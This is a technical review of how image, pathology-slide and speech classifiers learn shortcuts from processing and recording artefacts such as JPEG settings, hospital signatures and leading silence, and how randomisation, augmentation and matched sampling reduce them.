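Changing an image can introduce new cues. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) cut CIFAR-10 test images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which researchers often do to find out whether a network relies on shape. Five networks trained in the ordinary way all tended to mistake the shuffled images for trucks, because the cuts create strong horizontal and vertical edges. Their accuracy fell partly because of these added edges. It therefore helps to check which class the errors go to in a test with the pairing reversed. If heavily compressed slides of every kind are classified as "tumour", the blocky edges may resemble something the network has learned about tumours.

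An artefact added during training is much less likely to become a shortcut if it appears equally often in every class. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett argue that such artefacts can even help a network learn better features, so they aren't a reason to avoid augmentation. A shortcut is more likely when only some classes or sources go through the extra processing, for example when a grey box covers the tag only in horse pictures.

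Augmentation can also strengthen a cue that was already in the data. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on animal photographs with and without standard augmentation (random flips and crops). Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. But adding a spider web to random images raised confidence in "spider" by an average of 15% in the augmented networks and only 1% in the others. This may be because a random crop sometimes removes the spider and leaves a picture of a web still labelled "spider". The program chose crops without regard to class, so the crop settings contained no information about the label, yet the networks came to rely more on the background.

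## Image encoders before and after randomisation

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use to classify or search pictures. Developers usually download an encoder that someone else has trained on millions of images and use it without changing its weights. They inherit whatever it learned about compression, resizing and cameras, and it is too late for them to randomise its training data.

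### What encoders record about processing and cameras

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 encoders. Eleven were trained with labels to classify ImageNet photographs, 12 were self-supervised, and 24 were image-text encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match pictures with their captions.

To test whether encoders record processing settings, researchers applied randomly chosen settings to ImageNet pictures and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's representation. There were six JPEG settings (three quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour), so guessing would be right 17% of the time. With the best image-text encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time. It also exceeded 80% when identifying which of three sharpening levels or which of three resizing amounts had been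 used, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Self-supervised encoders generally recorded the least about these settings.

Camera settings are harder to test because the content of a picture can reveal them. Ramos and colleagues masked the central 90% of each picture, which left too little for any encoder to recognise ImageNet objects. Most image-text encoders could still distinguish smartphone pictures from those of other cameras more than 70% of the time using only the remaining border, compared with 50% for guessing.

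To test whether a trace in the representation affects recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours among labelled reference pictures. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the reference pictures had one compression setting and the test picture had another. The effects were large when compression correlated with class. In one example, four of the ten nearest pictures showed the right kind of object when every picture had the same compression. Eight did when only pictures of the right class shared the test picture's compression, and two did when only pictures of the wrong classes shared it.

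The type of camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder to find the matching picture. An encoder's near-perfect results could drop below 85% when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. The drop was again largest for image-text encoders.

The researchers suspected that augmentation explained the difference, since self-supervised training changes its pictures drastically and image-text training mostly doesn't. In the supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, they trained a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. With these augmentations, a classifier was much worse at recovering the processing settings, and those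 settings disturbed recognition much less. The effect on camera settings was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder trained without heavy augmentation, records less than CLIP.

### Measuring encoding and distraction

The 2025 experiments did not establish why encoders pick up these traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that they are shortcuts, learned because processing and camera settings correlate with content in the training data. They use three measures:

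- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear classifier that recovers a setting from the frozen representation. It measures how much the encoder records.
- Semantic prediction is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that recovers the ImageNet class. It measures how useful the encoder remains.
- Semantic prediction distraction measures how much the setting interferes with recognising the class.

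For processing settings, distraction is

Δ = |A_pos-same − A_neg-same|,

where A_pos-same is the accuracy when only reference pictures of the right class share the test picture's setting, and A_neg-same is the accuracy when only those of the wrong classes do. For cameras, it is the difference in successful retrievals between the two conditions of the smartphone test.

A simplified calculation shows why metadata prediction and distraction can differ. Suppose the nearest reference picture of the right class has a similarity of 0.62 to the test picture, the nearest one of a wrong class has 0.58, and sharing a compression setting adds 0.10. If only the right class shares the setting, it has the higher similarity, 0.72 to 0.58. If only the wrong class shares it, the wrong class is higher, 0.68 to 0.62. With original similarities of 0.80 and 0.50, the right class would be higher in both cases.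 Distraction is the share of pictures for which the gap between classes is smaller than the similarity added by a shared setting. An encoder can record compression very clearly and still have little distraction if it separates the classes well.

### Tying 22 JPEG settings to ImageNet classes

Stojnić and colleagues first compared networks trained on the standard ImageNet with networks trained on a larger version that has about 21,000 classes. JPEG settings correlate slightly more strongly with the classes in the larger version, and the networks trained on it were more sensitive to metadata. This is weak evidence, since the two versions differ in many other ways and both correlations are tiny (0.047 and 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1).

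They then controlled the correlation themselves. They combined 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They gave a chosen share of the pictures in each class that class's setting, and gave each of the rest a random one. When every picture has its class's setting, knowing the setting narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on each version of the data.

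Metadata prediction and distraction increased as the correlation grew. Only strong correlations noticeably reduced semantic prediction on the original test pictures. But accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures, as it usually does when a test set shares the training set's shortcut.

When each picture's setting was assigned at random, accuracy at predicting the JPEG setting fell close to chance, below that of the network trained on the original ImageNet. This is the most direct evidence that randomisation changes what a network represents. Making the setting independent of the label doesn't guarantee this drop, so the variety of settings may have helped too. The six settings in the JPEG test were all among the 22 used in training, so the network had seen every class at every setting it was tested on.

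Stojnić and colleagues measured JPEG prediction by recompressing the test images, so the result doesn't show whether the network still responds to traces of the images' original compression.

The pattern also held for two vision transformers, which are a different type of network, and when the researchers varied resizing by class instead of compression. The effect was stronger when whole classes had their own setting than when the correlation was spread over some pictures in every class. A developer who mixes sources should therefore look first for classes that come almost entirely from one source.

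To study camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues used captioned pictures from Re-LAION-2B, a very large collection of images from the web. About 40 million of them still have camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then selected three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with strong, natural and weak correlations between topic and camera settings. Networks trained on the strong set had the highest distraction and the worst semantic prediction, while those trained on the weak set generally did best on both. The results for metadata prediction were less clear. Selecting training pictures can therefore help with steps that software cannot rerun, but it discards most of the pictures.

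### Augmentation and an added layer

Developers don't always know which settings to randomise. Stojnić and colleagues also tried remedies for ImageNet's natural correlations. Their usual training recipe already includes RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes to each picture. Removing individual changes from RandAugment generally increased sensitivity. Adding blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings. Combining colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion substantially reduced sensitivity to both. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive of the large encoders, uses the same combination.

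For an encoder that is already trained, they add a linear layer f that transforms the representation, and train it against a classifier h that tries to recover the JPEG setting. The training alternates between two steps, ten times in all:

1. Keep f fixed and train h to recover the setting.
2. Keep h fixed and train f to make recovery difficult, without moving the representation too far.

The second step minimises the sum of three terms. In these terms, x_i is the original representation of picture i, σ is the logistic function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) and M is the number of settings.

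- −α log σ(f(x_i) · x_i / τ), averaged over pictures, keeps the new representation close to the old one.
- −β log(1 − σ(f(x_i) · f(x_j) / τ)), summed over pairs of pictures that share a setting and divided by the square of the number of pictures, pushes such pairs apart.
- γ KL(1/M ‖ h(f(x_i))), averaged over pictures, is zero when h gives every setting the same probability and grows as h becomes more certain.

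The weights α, β and γ are 40, 20 and 1, and τ is 0.1. With these values, a pair that shares a setting adds about 2.1β to the sum in the second term if its dot product is 0.2, and about 0.13β if it is −0.2. This directly counteracts the similarity bonus in the earlier example. No term uses the ImageNet classes.

The table compares the remedies on a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. "Augmentation" means adding colour jitter, blur and greyscale. The prediction columns show accuracy in per cent, and the distraction columns are in percentage points.

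| Remedy | JPEG prediction | Resizing prediction | Camera maker prediction | Semantic prediction | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 63.4 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 53.1 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 56.1 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 46.9 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

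Distraction fell much more than prediction accuracy. With both remedies, JPEG distraction dropped by almost 90%, but a newly trained classifier still identified the JPEG setting 24.7% of the time, against 17% by chance. The drop in distraction matters more for recognising objects. However, the linear layer was trained to defeat a linear classifier and tested only against linear classifiers, so a larger network trained on top of the representation might still use the remaining trace.

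The remedies lowered semantic prediction by 0.9 to 1.7 points here. On the large pretrained encoders, the added layer left semantic prediction unchanged or slightly improved it. In every case, the layer trained only on JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to other settings.

### Randomising a setting and destroying detail

Random compression within a moderate range of qualities leaves most of the fine detail in the picture, so the network can still use it. Random blur removes fine detail along with any traces it contains, and nobody has to list the settings that left those traces. This makes blur useful against unknown artefacts, but blur also removes any real evidence at the same scale.

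Slight blurring does little harm on ImageNet because a blurred dog is still easy to recognise. A pathologist may need the texture of a cell nucleus, which a network trained on blurred slides may learn to ignore. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that methods that constrain the model instead of altering the images can also suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

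Randomising a setting looks like the better choice when the developer knows what it is. It brought JPEG prediction close to chance, whereas the three augmentations only lowered it from 37.3% to 30.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the augmentations, which did not include compression. For a task that depends on fine detail, I expect it is safest to randomise the known settings first, then add blur only if distraction remains and the blur does not reduce task accuracy much.

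### Pictures unlike the training data

If encoders use pipeline traces as shortcuts, making them less sensitive to those traces should help most on images where the usual correlations don't hold. Stojnić and colleagues tested the ResNet50 on three such datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the augmentations raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7%. On ImageNet-Sketch, they raised it from 26.4% to 30.0%. On ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs, accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.0%.

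Lower metadata sensitivity may not be the main cause of these gains. Sketches have little colour, so training on greyscale pictures probably helps with them directly. The added layer tests the effect of sensitivity more cleanly because it learns only from JPEG settings. It improved many of the pretrained encoders on these collections. The most sensitive ones, the image-text encoders and the supervised ConvNeXt, gained the most. It sometimes made less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2 worse. A developer should therefore measure distraction first and leave the encoder unchanged if there is little to remove.

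### Does fixing one shortcut worsen others?

Stojnić and colleagues say their results contradict *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which found that mitigating one shortcut often amplified another. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. In the training set, the background and an object beside the car each match the label 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops, compared with data distributed like the training set, when one or both cues don't match the label. The corrected networks use Group DRO, which optimises for the worst-performing group.

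| Cue labels given to Group DRO | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the drop when the object was wrong, and correcting for the object doubled the drop when the background was wrong. General augmentation could also increase these drops. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised the drop for a wrong background from 15.3 to 45.0 points.

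*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more on the remaining cue. In a simplified linear model, the real feature and each cue either add their weight to the score for the right answer or subtract it. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3. With the usual background and a wrong object, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the answer is right. Randomising the background removes its weight, so the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps offset it. When both cues are wrong, randomising the background raises the total from −2.5 to −1.

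In this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as a developer randomises more cues, although accuracy on other groups can. The Group DRO results are consistent with this, since correcting for either cue alone reduced the drop in accuracy when both were wrong. Alavi found the same pattern on Waterbirds photographs with an added watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was wrong, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

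The most important difference from the compression experiments is probably how the cues relate to each other. A background and a fire hydrant are separate objects, and a network can ignore one while using the other. Compression, resizing and sharpening all change fine detail, so the same internal features may respond to all of them. When Stojnić and colleagues tied only JPEG settings to the classes, their network also kept resizing information in its deep layers, where a network trained on the original ImageNet begins to discard it. If the features are shared, weakening them for one setting weakens them for the others. Alavi's model rules out this transfer because it gives each cue its own feature. In an experiment with eight separate planted cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were wrong.

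The training also differs. Group DRO still rewards correct labels, so a network that loses one cue can gain by using another. The added layer is trained without labels, so its training doesn't reward switching cues. Training with augmentation still does, and Stojnić and colleagues did not measure whether their less sensitive networks relied more on backgrounds or watermarks. They may have, since Shah and colleagues had earlier found that random crops strengthened a background cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a model that avoids known shortcuts doesn't necessarily use meaningful features.

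The two results are therefore compatible. Treating one pipeline artefact may well reduce sensitivity to related ones, but there is no good reason to expect it to reduce reliance on a visible cue. A direct test would be to measure the drops for a wrong background and a wrong object before and after randomising compression. To handle several known visible cues, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each type of augmentation and combine the layers' outputs depending on the image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

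### Generated images

Stojnić and colleagues expected pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to be free of pipeline traces, because no camera took them and a developer can save them all the same way. They trained a network on generated pictures of the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same high-quality compression. A classifier using this network could still recover JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time. Distraction was 2.0 points for JPEG and 6.1 for resizing, similar to the figures for a network trained on real photographs.

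One suggested explanation is that the generator had learned to imitate the traces in its own training pictures, along with their links to the content. Another possible explanation is that the network could not learn to ignore other settings because the researchers equalised the compression instead of randomising it. Compressing the generated pictures at random qualities and training again would help to separate the two explanations.

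Sensitivity to fine detail helps detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues used their ResNet50 networks to find each picture's nearest neighbour, then gave the picture that neighbour's label, real or generated. The network trained on the original ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, little better than guessing. Those trained with strong links between JPEG settings and classes did noticeably better. The researchers think this partly explains why CLIP, which encodes so much about processing, works well as a detector.

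Other evidence suggests that CLIP also uses larger structures. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) cites experiments in which CLIP-based detectors kept working after resizing and compression that made conventional detectors fail. Those larger structures may become less useful as generators improve. In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a CLIP-based detector failed almost completely on pictures from recent generators, while a detector built on features learned from camera metadata still worked. Removing pipeline traces from an encoder could therefore make it better at recognising objects but worse at recognising fakes, so a developer who needs both may have to keep two versions of the representation.

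## Medical scans, speech and generated-image detection

In medical images, speech recordings and generated pictures, the genuine evidence for a label can be as faint as the artefacts left by the data pipeline, and sometimes both are found in the same fine detail. Researchers have tried to break the link between these artefacts and the labels by resampling, recolouring, trimming and recompressing the data, and several have measured how much of the artefacts remained.

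### Chest X-rays from two hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues built a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. They trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They tested it on new images from both and on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

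| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The score of 0.931 was misleading because much of it probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. Recognising the hospital can't help to rank patients within it, and the network scored only 0.805 within one hospital and 0.733 within the other. It did no worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the true score there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.

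A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The labels marking the patient's left or right side were strong clues, but many other regions of the image also helped identify the hospital, so masking the labels would not have hidden it.

Zech and colleagues therefore changed the sampling instead of the images. They drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. The AUC available from the hospital alone is

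AUC = ½ + ½ (s₁ − s₀),

where s₁ is the share of pneumonia patients who come from the hospital with the higher rate, and s₀ is the share of the other patients who do. With rates of 9% and 1%, s₁ is 0.90 and s₀ is 0.48, which gives 0.71. With 5% at both, the hospital is worth nothing and the AUC is 0.5. The trained networks behaved accordingly. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. With rates of 9% and 1%, it did better on its own hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

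Making the pneumonia rate equal across hospitals removes the correlation between pneumonia and every trace of the hospital, including traces that nobody has listed. However, lowering Mount Sinai's rate to the NIH's 1.2% while keeping all its other images would mean discarding about 98% of its pneumonia images.

Some datasets can't be balanced. If all the COVID-19 X-rays come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, no choice of sample can make the sources equally common in both groups. Müller and colleagues, who trained the lens that paints over shortcuts, cite DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who found that marks specific to a hospital or device served as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. They also cite a study of pooled X-ray databases in which networks used the patient's position, the type of machine and the size of the image.

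### Pathology slides after colour correction

With tissue slides, developers more often change the images. Stain normalisation equalises the slides by recolouring them all towards a common standard, while stain augmentation randomises their colours by shifting them during training.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested how well normalisation and colour augmentation hide which hospital a slide came from. They trained networks to identify the submitting hospital using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. On the original slides, the average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. It stayed above 0.85 for every cancer after every normalisation method they tried, and colour augmentation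 did not prevent recognition either. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered the AUC most, but the networks could still identify the hospital.

Howard and colleagues compared colour measures, such as the average amount of red, with texture measures, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate. Normalising the breast cancer slides made the hospitals more alike in some colour measures, but every texture measure still differed more between hospitals than any colour measure did.

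Normalisation doesn't fully remove staining differences. Howard and colleagues took 69 patients from a single hospital and added an artificial staining artefact to the slides of 23 of them. A network could pick out the 23 perfectly without normalisation, and still had an AUC of 0.934 with the most effective normalisation.

Colour correction may achieve little on the two-hospital slides if texture also identifies the hospital. Suppose the developer removes every colour difference, but texture still identifies the hospital 95% of the time. The hospital matches the diagnosis on 98% of the slides, so texture matches the diagnosis on 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or 93.2%. Colour carried 0.86 bits of information about the diagnosis and texture carries 0.64, so perfect colour randomisation would leave about three quarters of the information in place.

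The colour of a tissue image can reveal which hospital it came from, and so can the way the tissue was fixed, the scanner's focus and the resolution. The hospital is correlated with the diagnosis because hospitals treat different patients. Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six cancers they studied, and that most breast cancer patients at two of the hospitals got worse within three years. Recolouring the images cannot remove these differences, and should not, because they are in the tissue itself.

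More recent networks, including the ten large pathology networks compared in 2025, have the same problem. *Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks of identical design on TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures identified a slide's institution 70% of the time, while features from the network trained to classify TCGA cancers identified it more than 86% of the time. The second network may have learned to use the institution as a shortcut for classifying cancers, although seeing slides during training could also have made it better at telling them apart.

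Howard and colleagues point out that most evaluations of stain augmentation measure accuracy on validation slides, not whether the hospital can still be identified. Accuracy can rise because the network tolerates new colours better, even if it still identifies the hospital from texture. Training a classifier to predict the hospital from the augmented network's features would test for this. Group DRO, which Delzer and Bender tested on Camelyon17, avoids part of the difficulty because it needs only the hospital's name, not a list of the traces the hospital leaves in its slides.

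Howard and colleagues correct the evaluation with preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all slides from a hospital in the same fold so that no network is tested on a hospital it has trained on. An optimisation program assigns the hospitals so that each fold has nearly the same proportion of patients with each outcome. Across 58 outcomes, such as mutations and survival, AUC was on average 0.069 lower than with ordinary cross-validation, and 0.291 lower in the worst case. Of the 56 outcomes that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer did. The networks may still use the signature as much as before, but doing so no longer raises their scores.

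### Silence in deepfake speech

ASVspoof 2019 is a standard dataset for training models to tell genuine from synthetic speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the dataset's genuine recordings begin and end with much longer silences than most of the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems don't produce it.

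Müller and colleagues tested how well a small network could detect fake recordings from only the duration of the silence at the start. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly rejected 15.1% of genuine recordings and wrongly accepted 15.1% of fakes. Guessing gives 50%.

They then trained three larger networks on the original audio, on random 2.4-second excerpts, and on audio with the silence trimmed from both ends. The excerpts are a rough form of randomisation, because they don't always include the start of the recording. The table gives equal error rates on the evaluation set.

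| Network | Original audio | Random excerpts | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three networks did worse than the one given only its duration. They still did well on the development set, with error rates below 9%. The development fakes come from the same six synthesis methods as the training fakes, whereas the evaluation set uses 13 attacks, most of them built on other methods. The silence had apparently masked how poorly the networks detected fakes made by unfamiliar methods.

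#### What trimming leaves behind

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested how well trimming removes the clues that silence gives a classifier. They cut everything at the ends of a recording that was at least 40 decibels quieter than its loudest part. Before trimming, a classifier that used only silence measurements had an error rate of 18.8% or 23.4%, depending on how they defined silence. After trimming, the error rate rose to between 32.7% and 35.6%, which was still clearly better than guessing. One reason silence remains is that a click or other brief sound sometimes comes before the opening pause, so the program cuts at the click and keeps the pause.

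Stricter trimming may remove quiet speech. At a threshold of 15 decibels, the program removed more than half of the typical genuine recording.

Elabid and Arar also trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a speech encoder whose weights they left unchanged. They tested them on ASVspoof and on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. These are the error rates for one version of the classifier on the fourth layer:

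| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

Trimming silence raises the error rate fourfold on ASVspoof but seems to lower it on In-the-Wild, from 18.3% to 15.1%, though the 95% interval for the change just includes zero. The improvement was clearer at several other layers and absent at the two deepest. The silence cue is reversed on In-the-Wild, where fakes typically open with 0.24 seconds of silence and genuine recordings with none, so the pattern a classifier learns from ASVspoof is wrong there.

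#### Duration and content

Trimming silence from a recording removes its duration as a cue, but also removes breathing, faint lip sounds and microphone noise, which synthesisers imitate badly. Müller and colleagues consider these sounds legitimate evidence for detecting synthetic speech and object only to the uneven durations.

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) masked either the silence or the speech to separate their effects. The proportion of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech. For voice conversion, which alters a genuine recording and keeps its pauses, the content of the silence mattered more. Even after retraining without silence, the detectors they studied made many more errors on speech from end-to-end neural text-to-speech systems.

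Elabid and Arar's results for individual attacks fit the first finding better than the second. Error rates rose by 17 to 24 points for fakes from one text-to-speech system, but changed little for two of the three voice-conversion attacks and fell slightly for the third. Elabid and Arar did not trim the pauses inside each recording, which may have preserved enough of the content.

A developer who wants to keep the content could shorten the opening silence of each genuine recording to a length drawn at random from those of the fakes. This discards most of the genuine silence, since the typical opening silence lasts 0.77 seconds in genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds in fakes. Lengthening the fakes' silences instead would require pasting in sound that the synthesiser did not make, and the detector might learn to recognise the edit.

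### Room noise in Alzheimer's recordings

In a second speech dataset, the background noise during silences revealed the label. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, studied the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They became suspicious when a network they trained on the recordings was 97.2% accurate, compared with about 80% on similar datasets.

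They next trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It predicted the participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice 83.1% of the time. On a Mandarin dataset, the same test gave 64.1%. They then joined the silent stretches of each recording and trained on those alone, which gave 98.9%. They did not use the durations of the pauses, so they concluded that the network was using background noise and other features of the recording environment.

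To equalise the conditions, Liu and colleagues filtered out steady noise and scaled every recording to the same peak volume. They did the same to the Mandarin recordings, where they had found no such problem. The table gives accuracy before and after this processing.

| Audio | Pitt corpus | Mandarin dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% → 82.0% | 81.0% → 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 74.8% |
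| Silences | 98.9% → 63.1% | 57.3% → 58.8% |

Accuracy in the Mandarin column hardly changed, so the processing probably did not damage the evidence in the speech, and the drop on the Pitt corpus probably came mostly from losing the shortcut. The ASVspoof results can't show in the same way that trimming is harmless, because every detector trained on that dataset had access to the silence cue.

Some of the cue may remain, because an accuracy of 63.1% on 260 recordings is about four standard errors above guessing if the two groups were about equal in size. A noise filter that targets steady sounds would miss echoes and the microphone's tone. Adding the same varied noises and echoes to both groups during training might address these, though Liu and colleagues did not try it.

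Trimming the pauses would be a poor remedy because their length could be a symptom of Alzheimer's. A person with the disease may pause because they can't find a word.

### JPEG and PNG in generated-image detection

Programs that detect generated images face a similar problem with file formats. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets for training such detectors. In all six, most of the real images had been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated ones were PNGs, a lossless format. In most of the datasets, the image sizes also differed, because each generator produces images of one fixed size and real photographs vary.

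Researchers studied the GenImage dataset in detail. It combines ImageNet photographs, most of them saved at JPEG quality 96, with pictures from eight image generators. Compressing the generated pictures even slightly made detectors classify many of them as real. This did not prove that the detectors relied on compression differences to identify generated pictures, since compression might have destroyed traces left by the generators.

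Grommelt and colleagues therefore ran the opposite test on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such traces to destroy. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the photographs as real. This rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60, because the detector was treating compression as a sign that a picture is real.

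The detectors' mistakes on real images clustered among those about as large as the generator's output. The detector for BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 pixels wide, classified most real images correctly but was less accurate when one side was between 100 and 150 pixels.

#### Matching the two classes

Grommelt and colleagues removed the compression cue by keeping only real images saved at quality 96 and compressing the generated ones once at the same quality. They explain that random compression during training would be less thorough because it would compress the real images twice and the generated ones only once.

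To control for the size cue, they used three generators that produce 512 by 512 pixel pictures, and chose real images between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. They also took equal numbers of real and generated pictures from each ImageNet class. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table shows each detector's average accuracy on pictures from all eight generators after training on pictures from only one.

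| Detector | Original training data | Matched compression and size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points, although the detectors had less than a quarter of the data. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Grommelt and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

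A detector might also separate the classes by the style of their source collections, since the real images in GenImage come from ImageNet and Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) addresses this by generating variants of each real image, so that the two classes show nearly the same content. If the real image and its variants then go through the same resizing and compression, they differ in little besides the traces left by the generator.

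Testing needs the same care as training. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate averages for collections with compressed and uncompressed real images. In the uncompressed collections, neither the real nor the generated images have JPEG traces, so a detector that relies on them should do noticeably worse there.

### When randomising erases the evidence

Stojnić and colleagues' comparison of encoders suggested that detectors of generated images depend on fine detail. Heavy compression or blur during training may therefore remove the evidence that an image was generated along with the shortcut.

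Grommelt and colleagues' compression tests suggest where this begins. The table compares the average accuracy of detectors trained on the original GenImage with that of detectors trained only on images at quality 96, without the size matching, when both are tested on images at lower qualities.

| Quality of test images | Original training data | All training images at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
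| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

At quality 60, even the corrected detectors were only a little better than guessing. Either the compression had destroyed most of the evidence, or the detectors failed because they had never trained on such images. Training new detectors at quality 60, with both classes matched, would show which. The answer probably depends on the generator, since the detector trained on BigGAN worked almost as well at quality 60 as at higher qualities.

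Moderate randomisation can still help. Grommelt and colleagues cite earlier work in which random compression and added noise made detectors better at recognising pictures from unfamiliar generators. The choice of operation also matters. Some developers crop images to a standard size instead of resizing them, because resizing destroys fine detail. However, objects appear larger in crops from larger images, so some of the size cue remains.

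### Telling a nuisance from evidence

These cases suggest that an artefact is worth keeping if the thing being detected produces it and it will still be present, with the same meaning, in the examples the model is used on. They also suggest that developers should randomise or equalise any artefact from a step that could have been identical for both classes.

JPEG compression in GenImage fails the first condition because anyone can save a generated picture as a JPEG. Room noise in the Pitt corpus and scanner texture in TCGA also fail it. A quick check is to process both classes the same way, starting from the least processed files, and see whether the difference persists.

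The second condition is needed because a generator can cause a difference that is an unreliable sign of generation. Stable Diffusion produces pictures of 512 by 512 pixels in GenImage, but resizing them removes the clue. Text-to-speech systems tend to produce short silences, but Zhang and colleagues found a dataset in which speech from one such system, Tacotron 2, had about as much silence as genuine speech. They also showed that a forger can attack a detector by attaching silence to a fake. Testing on independently collected data, as Elabid and Arar did, is the best way to catch a cue of this kind.

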